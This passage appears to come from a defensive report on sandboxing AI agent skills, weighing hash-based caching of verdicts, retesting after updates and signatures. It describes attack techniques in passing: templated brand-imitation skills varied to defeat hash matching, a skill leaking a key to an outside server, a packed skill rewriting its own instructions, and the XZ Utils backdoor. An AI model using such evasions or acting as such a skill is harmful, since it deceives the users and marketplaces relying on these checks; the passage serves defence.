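A sandbox can avoid repeating work by storing each verdict under the item's hash. If the same skill appears in another marketplace or the same attachment goes to 500 employees, the system looks up the hash and returns the earlier verdict almost instantly.

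Storing verdicts by hash works only for exact copies, because changing a single character produces a different hash. The publisher of the 85 brand imitations used one template with 26 identical lines but changed the brand name and other details each time, so stored verdicts would not have saved any of those runs. A search for shared text could have grouped the skills for the reviewers to check together.

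A clean result also applies only to the test agent, task and environment that produced it, so the system should store these details with the hash and test the item again when the company changes its model. A malicious verdict stays valid longer, because a skill that has sent a fake key to a stranger's server is still unsafe under a new model.

An update also voids a clean verdict, because nobody has tested the new code. *Beyond Prompt Injection* recommends that the hash also cover a tool's dependencies, since an attacker could change those instead. If every skill in a marketplace of 100,000 were updated once a month, retesting them with SkillDetonate would keep about six machines running all the time. Marketplaces could afford this, but the retests would also produce more false alarms.

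Ji and colleagues suggest rechecking the hash before each use, which would also catch a packed skill that has written new instructions into its own folder. The check would break legitimate skills that update themselves and would not help against a disguised skill that was malicious from the start.

A publisher's digital signature can't replace a new test, because it shows who released an update but not what the update does. *Beyond Prompt Injection* cites XZ Utils, a widely used compression library for Linux, where a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. Every release in those two years could have been harmless and passed a sandbox test, but those results would not have applied to the release with the backdoor.

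A marketplace can keep offering the old version while the new one waits to be tested. For most updates, a delay of a few minutes makes no difference. But if the sandbox raises a false alarm on an update that fixes a security hole, users have to keep the vulnerable version until a person has reviewed the alarm.
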